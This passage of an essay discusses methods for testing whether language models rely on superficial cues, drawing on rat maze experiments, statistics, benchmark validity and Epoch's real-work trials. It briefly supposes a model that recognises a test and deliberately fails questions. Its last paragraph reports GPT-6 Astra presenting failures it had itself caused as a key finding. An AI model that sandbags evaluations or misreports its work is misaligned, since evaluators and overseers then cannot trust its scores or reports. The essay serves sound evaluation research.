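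This would not show that the model uses length on questions it can answer. But Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that blurring the photographs strengthened models' preference for longer options, which suggests that models may rely more on length when other evidence is weak. A tester should therefore include questions that are moderately difficult for the model as well as easy ones.

### Four possible outcomes

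| Outcome | Right answers after the real change | Wrong answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content followed | About as many as after the sham change | Spread over the wrong options | The model did not need this cue |
| Cue followed | Fewer | Mostly the cued option | The cue often outweighed the content |
| Both abandoned | Fewer | Spread over the wrong options | The conflict or the change itself disrupted the model |
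| Slow recovery | Fewer at first, then as many as after the sham change | Mostly the cued option at first | The model stopped following the cue after some questions |

A model that follows the content after the change may still have used the cue before it, when both led to the same answer.

In the invented example, the model mainly followed the cue, but it still answered 60% of the questions correctly. Perhaps the cue outweighed the content only on questions where the model was unsure. To help check this, evaluators could sort the questions by how often the model answers them correctly when all the options are equally long.

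When a model abandons both, it resembles Brown and Moore's rats, which followed neither the moved patterns nor their own sense of position. A preference for one answer letter could produce the same result. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that one of their trained models answered D to 54% of questions that had no added cue. A model that always answers D will seem to resist any cue that points to A, B or C. Testers can detect such a preference by putting the correct and cued options in each position equally often.

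A test can detect slow recovery only if it includes several questions after the change. If the longest option is wrong in all of them, the model may recover by learning a new shortcut, which is to avoid the longest option. After the first few questions where the longest option is wrong, the tester should therefore make it right in a quarter of the questions and measure how often the model picks it in the others.

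Card-sorting tests measure recovery in more detail. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) counts how often a model returns to a rule that feedback has ruled out. It separately counts errors the model makes after three correct answers in a row, when it seemed to have found the new rule. Ye adds that going back to an old tool shows a failure to abandon it only if the agent had previously settled on it. Similarly, a model that never favoured long options before the change cannot be slow to give them up.

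### How many runs are enough

The margin of 7 points assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. They would not be if the tester had used only 20 sets of questions, with ten runs of each, since runs with the same questions tend to have similar results. If those results had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow by a factor of

√(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.7,

and the margin would be about 11 points. Several answers from one run raise the same problem. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading benchmark.

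*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the second, because a different set might have given a different score. Repeating each run many times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but it cannot make up for having too few questions.

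*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, for a fixed number of questions, using pairing and repetition together can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

Showing that a cue has no important effect takes more data than finding a large effect. Suppose the tester decides beforehand to ignore any drop smaller than 3 points. If 26% of pairs disagree, as in the example, the tester would need about 1,100 pairs for a margin of error of 3 points. With only 200 pairs, an observed drop of zero would be compatible with a real drop of 6 points.

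The tester should also choose the cue, the moment of change and the scoring rule before seeing the results. Someone who tests 20 cues that have no effect, each at the usual 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends writing down such plans in advance and adjusting prompts on questions that don't count toward the final score.

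Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Where the test can mislead

A model that ignores an option's length may still use the pattern in the wrong options' digits, the position of the right answer or a cue that nobody has thought of. Moving a maze's arms moved every scent and mark at once, but lengthening an option leaves most of a question's other features in place. Changing several features together would cover more cues, though a drop in score would then be harder to explain.

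Very high and very low scores are also hard to interpret. If a model gets 99% right after either change, length did not matter on questions this easy, but it might on harder ones. If it scores close to 25% when all the options are equally long, it has little knowledge for the cue to override. Testers need questions between these extremes, but cannot rely on the question writers' difficulty ratings to find them. NIST found only a weak relationship between those ratings and how difficult the questions were for models in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark.

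An abrupt change might also make a model suspect a test, and searching its written reasoning for such suspicions would not catch them all.

Once developers know about the test, they may train models to pass it. Gupta and colleagues show how such training could fail. They used two small models to study four ways of training a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made wrong hints less influential, but correct hints lost about as much influence, because the models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to tell good ones from bad.

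The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. During training, the hint had always come before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Gupta and colleagues identified a few components in each model that carried the hint's influence. Resetting them corrected most of the errors that hints still caused, so the training had not removed the mechanism.

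In the same way, training on the mid-run test could teach a model to ignore or avoid long options without making it better at the questions. The three copies would help reveal avoidance, because a model that avoids long options would do worse when the right option was the longest than when all the options were equally long. Testing the model with cues not used in training would provide a further check.

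Keeping the questions secret helps too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that prevents models from seeing its test data in advance. But developers could still train a model on other questions with the same kind of change.

### From a steady score to a claim about ability

If a model's score holds up after the change, it is less likely that the score depended on the original surface features. Whether the benchmark measures what its name suggests is a broader question, which psychologists call construct validity. Bean and colleagues define it as the extent to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. They found some evidence of construct validity for 53% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

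Resistance to misleading cues cannot make up for a poor choice of questions. Bean and colleagues point out that exams that forbid calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model might solve every question on such an exam by sound reasoning and still make mistakes with larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

The names of benchmarks can also suggest distinctions that the scores do not support. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, although they should have if the two kinds of benchmark measured separate abilities. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings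 more strongly than a shared subject did.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability might drive scores on many benchmarks, which could explain why reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate. Their correlations cannot show whether a particular model relied on a feature of the test format. Changing the format mid-run can test this for one feature at a time.

The mid-run test needs its own evidence of validity before anyone uses it to predict performance elsewhere. A tester could measure the drop for several dozen models, then give the same models realistic work in which the cue is absent. If the drop predicts performance, then among models with similar benchmark scores, those with smaller drops should do better at that work.

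## Where the comparison between rats and models holds and where it fails

The logic of a mid-run test comes from experiments on rats, so its conclusions depend on how far that logic applies to models. The table lists the main cases. In the last two, the testers removed a cue instead of setting it against another, so those cases can't show which of two cues had more influence.

| Experiment | What the testers changed | What stayed | Cue that won | Inference |
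|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olton and Samuelson, rats | Positions of the arms | The room | Places in the room | The rats remembered places |
| Suzuki, Augerinos and Black, rats | Landmarks, rotated as a set | The maze | The landmarks | The rats recognised places by sight |
| Dale and Innis, rats | The maze, turned halfway round | The room | Places for sighted rats, arms for rats blinded before training | Similar scores came from different cues |
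| Packard and McGaugh, rats | The starting arm | The room | Place on Day 8, turn on Day 16 | Practice changed the cue |
| Geirhos and colleagues, image networks | Surface texture | Shape | Texture for the networks, shape for people | Texture outweighed shape in the networks |
| Langosco and colleagues, game agent | The coin | The end of the level | The way to the end of the level | The agent had not learned to seek the coin |
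| Atabuzzaman and colleagues, GPT-4o | Which bird description was longest | The photograph | Length, on some questions | The model chose partly by length, though longer descriptions also held more information |
| Chen and colleagues, coding agents | Names of files and functions | The bug and its tests | None (cue removed) | Familiar names had helped |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra | Whether the setup kept private reasoning | The games | None (cue removed) | The model could not fully replace that reasoning with notes |

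The central argument applies to both rats and models because it doesn't depend on how the subject works internally. A tester can't tell from a score which of two rules a rat or a program is following unless the test makes those rules lead to different choices.

The psychologist Oscar Pfungst used the same reasoning to test Clever Hans, a horse who answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A German study in 1904 had concluded that Hans's abilities were genuine. Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Without needing a theory of horses' brains, Pfungst showed that Hans had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

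Other steps in the rat experiments do depend on facts about rats and mazes.

### One text for the task and its surroundings

A maze and its room are separate objects, so Olton and Samuelson could move one without moving the other. A prompt has no such boundary, because the question, options, instructions and any feedback reach the model in one text, and a word can belong to both the task and its surroundings. For example, a tool's name is a surface feature, but it usually also describes what the tool does.

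Mitchell's group ran into this problem with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. People saw the colours, while the models received text in which a number stood for each colour, such as 0 for black and 8 for light blue. The researchers meant the numbers as arbitrary labels, but in one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, a Gemini model proposed a rule based on the numbers' arithmetical properties. Its rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid, a mistake that people looking at colours could not have made.

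A tester who edits a prompt has to choose each feature to change, and may accidentally alter the task, as happened when *GSM-Symbolic* used larger numbers.

Agents' test setups can be more like mazes, since Chen and colleagues could rename a project's files and functions without changing the bug.

### Outside cues that identify a test

In Olton and Samuelson's laboratory, the cues outside the maze were the reliable ones. They applied only to that room, but there they always marked the same places. Cues outside a model's task may indicate that it is being tested, which may change how it answers. Changing the task's surface features could then change the score even if the model had never used the old ones to find answers.

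Copying a run at the moment of change only partly solves this. In the invented example from the mid-run test, the model scored 78% after the sham change and 60% after the real one. If it had recognised both copies as tests and deliberately failed 45% of the questions it would otherwise have got right, its scores would have been about 43% and 33%. The drop would have shrunk from 18 points to 10, and the tester would have underestimated both the model's ability and its dependence on the cue.

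Animal tests can also give the subject unintended cues. The horse Hans could still read Pfungst's expressions when Pfungst tried to suppress them, and using questioners who did not know the answers solved that problem. It is harder to keep a model from recognizing that a list of exam questions is an exam.

### What rats and models bring with them

Dale and Innis knew how much practice each rat had had in their maze, and six of the rats had never seen it. People who test models seldom know how much practice a model has had, and its training data may include the test itself. Mitchell adds that a model can construct an answer from similar questions it has seen, without having the general ability the test is meant to measure.

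An experimenter who rearranges a maze can be fairly sure that the new arrangement is unfamiliar to the rat. Someone testing a model needs evidence that it hasn't seen a question before, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built test items from text written after a known date.

Researchers also know a good deal about rats' senses. Because rats see colour poorly, the Oxford rats' apparent skill with painted walls looked suspicious. Zoladek and Roberts could remove sight and smell separately and check that the rats could no longer smell. A model's input is easier to record exactly, but it can be harder to foresee what will cause the model difficulty. Few people would guess that a bracket next to an answer letter could affect a score.

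Rats share an evolutionary history, so testing a few can provide rough evidence about healthy rats in general. Running one model a thousand times can measure that model precisely but may show little about the next model. For instance, when experimenters changed programs' inputs, GPT-5.2's score fell but the smaller GPT-5 Nano's did not.

### Performance and competence

If a score falls after a change and the tester has ruled out test recognition, the model may still have the ability being tested. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion.

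Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants. Babies stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity. When they drop their toys, the cause could be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

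In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid talking about what a model "knows", which may seem odd, by distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily question a model's successes but often take its failures at face value, though both can mislead.

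Counting only correct grids on ConceptARC would have given models too much credit for abstract reasoning. Mitchell's group asked o3 and models from the Claude and Gemini families to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grid was correct, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%. The remaining rules were wrong, or fitted the examples but missed the intended idea. The stated rules almost always matched the grids the models had produced, including the incorrect ones, which is some evidence that the models didn't invent the rules afterward.

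In the same study, the models did badly when they received the puzzles as images. Some of these failures were misleading, because the models stated the intended rule but then failed to apply it after misjudging the size of the grid.

An odd test format can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank asked language models to choose the better English sentence from a pair such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The probabilities often favoured the grammatical sentence more reliably than the models' explicit answers did, so a model can evidently track grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

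*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from false-belief tests, which involve predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the appropriate continuation.

### A disputed alphabet

Whether a failure is misleading can depend on how a researcher defines the ability being tested. Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" In the ordinary alphabet, the answer is pqrt. They then supplied alphabets with some letters in a different order. If x came straight after s, for example, the answer would be pqrx. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that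 the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues, who had earlier credited the models with this ability, replied that the new puzzles also required counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model had to keep track of positions, which these models did unreliably without a tool for running code. People could look back at the alphabet on the page. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the gap.

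A tester could check this by asking the model only which letter comes next in the altered alphabet. If the model fails at that, its failure on the full puzzle is poor evidence about its ability to make analogies. If it can find the next letter but cannot complete the puzzle, Lewis and Mitchell's interpretation becomes more plausible. The models in this dispute are old, but the same check would work on current ones.

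A model's defenders could explain away any failure this way, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

Firestone adds that reducing an obstacle to performance can confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees might fail to speak English because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but not the grammar. Similarly, nine image networks remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The only possible answers were "same" and "different", so a restricted choice of labels could not explain the failure.

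GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results fit both descriptions. It reached 99.9% when the setup kept the model's private reasoning, so its score in the standard setup understated its ability to work out unfamiliar games. The standard score was still a fair measure of how well the model could play with only its notes.

As with models, rats' failure in one setup may not mean that rats can't learn the task. Olton and Collison's arm group failed to follow plain arms in an open room, but other rats learned to follow distinctive arms in an enclosed maze.

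### The human standard

People's performance also changes with a task's format. Millière and Rathkopf describe a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper. Firestone describes an experiment on pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people but that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. The networks had to choose from a fixed list, and when people had to choose from a short list too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. For example, someone who has to call a pattern of bars a bagel, a starfish or a crossword puzzle may well choose "crossword puzzle".

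In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses "anthropofabulation" to name the common bias of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. He applies this to the complaint that neural networks need too much data, replying that people also learn from more examples than common sense supposes. The complaint draws on cases like the Go program AlphaGo, which trained on over 160,000 stored games and played more than 100 million against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000.

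*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that the same bias can affect grammar tests. Researchers may demand near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with human-like competence, but excuse people's mistakes as lapses of memory or attention.

A test can also put models at a disadvantage that its designer didn't intend. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

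A human baseline therefore helps in interpreting a drop in a model's score. If a model loses 18 points after a task is changed and people lose 15, most of the model's drop probably occurred because the task became harder in general. If people lose little or nothing, as Lewis and Mitchell found with their altered alphabets, general difficulty cannot explain the model's drop, though the change may still have made the task harder for models specifically.

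Fairness to the model matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on it. If the model will read thousands of badly labelled charts unsupervised, a company gains little from learning that its staff would have misread them too.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. They compare a model that has memorised a table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. The first model's table is useless for any sum it does not contain, whereas the second model's method is a form of competence even if no person adds that way.

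To judge a strategy they have labeled a shortcut, researchers have to find out where it stops working, and its strangeness is a poor guide to that. The rats that Dale and Innis blinded before training followed arms, unlike the sighted rats, but scored almost as well.

### Animal research as a model for AI testing

According to Buckner, the Animal-AI Olympics tests AI systems on dozens of tasks derived from research on animal cognition. Firestone describes the project's proposal for a virtual playground and a real copy of it, where machines and animals would find food, manipulate objects and avoid danger.

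A virtual arena restores the separation that prompts lack, because a programmer could exchange the arms of a simulated maze and leave the simulated room unchanged, much as Olton and Samuelson did with a real one. But Firestone warns that a difference between an animal's score and a machine's would be hard to interpret unless the researchers also considered what might hinder each of them. An agent may have to navigate using a low-resolution picture and a few movement commands, without a rat's paws and whiskers.

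The same test is not always fair to different subjects. Psychologists reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate them equally. Firestone describes an apparent difference between people and networks that depended on how the test images were chosen. People could recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrank past a certain size, when their accuracy collapsed, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches. The researchers had chosen those patches using people's responses. When others chose patches using the networks' responses, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.

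Before designing a cue test, a tester should therefore find features that the particular model is likely to use, because a change designed around human habits might miss them. In ConceptARC, for example, a tester thinking only about colours would have had no reason to vary the number codes.

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should above all copy the way psychologists challenge each other's explanations. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top after being helped. They varied when it bounced and found that infants tended to choose the puppet that appeared with the bouncing. The original study's first author then argued that the new puppet shows had obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories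 found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell calls this kind of exchange rare in AI evaluation. *GSM-Symbolic* is an exception, and its repeated reanalysis changed the conclusions considerably. Like the 2007 infant study, a published drop in a model's score is better treated as provisional until someone has tried to explain it another way.

### Scores that rise together

Cue tests examine one feature at a time, so showing general competence requires other evidence too, such as scores across many benchmarks. A cue specific to one benchmark should not help a model on unrelated ones, so a model that does well on many different benchmarks is less likely to depend entirely on a single cue.

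Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scale is useful to the extent that benchmark scores rise and fall together, but it hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

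Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

Even a high correlation leaves room for such reversals. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across many models, and the scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a tester uses one score to predict the other, the typical error is

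10 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.4 points.

That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it cannot reliably put two leading models in order.

Correlations between benchmark scores also don't show what causes them. A general ability could raise scores on every benchmark, but so could practice with a common answer format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format was a good predictor of similar rankings. Developers might also train models on material that resembles many benchmarks, which would raise the scores together even if the models did no better at other work.

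### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, which covered six models and 11 tasks.

In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models' near-tie on the index had correctly suggested similar results. Hong's November 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that in the next round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were again nearly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

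So two models with nearly equal index scores can do noticeably different work. How different is less certain, because there were so few tasks. If the November round also had 11, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, a 95% interval would extend

2.23 × 25/√11 ≈ 17 points

either way, as much as the gap itself. (The multiplier is 2.23 instead of the usual 1.96 because 11 tasks give only a rough estimate of the variation.) The tasks also come from one research organisation, and a law firm or a hospital might find a different gap.

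Hong and colleagues point out that a model with an average score of 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. A person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch also lowered the average by removing a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. As models master more tasks, the average over the remaining ones could stay low even while models take over more of the work.

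The study does not show why the index failed to predict the November gap. Benchmark-local cues might have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the index. Or the index might have measured some of the model's skills correctly but left out others that Epoch's work requires, such as judging which finding matters. Hong and colleagues observed that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. Running cue tests on the benchmarks in the index would help distinguish the two explanations.

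### Problems with no known answer

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics.

Models could not have reached these results through many of the shortcuts that work on exams, because there are no answer options to compare and guessing will not produce a valid proof. A model may still have learned its methods from published papers, as mathematicians do. In *MATH-Perturb*, models went wrong when they applied a remembered method to a problem it no longer fitted. The method in a correct proof does fit the problem, so the result should not be dismissed because the model learned the method from a paper.

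A proof is also good evidence of competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, because one success is enough to show that the system can produce it. But the system may include more than the model. OpenAI uses the word "helped", and how much mathematicians and surrounding software contribute can vary from one proof to another.

How reliable the system is remains a separate matter. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

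1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The ability to solve a problem once in a thousand attempts is very useful if a proof-checking program can discard the failures, but much less useful if a person has to read every attempt to find the good one. To estimate a model's reliability, researchers would need to know how many problems it had tried and how many attempts it had made, including the failed ones.

Much of Epoch's work has no automatic check of this kind. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.
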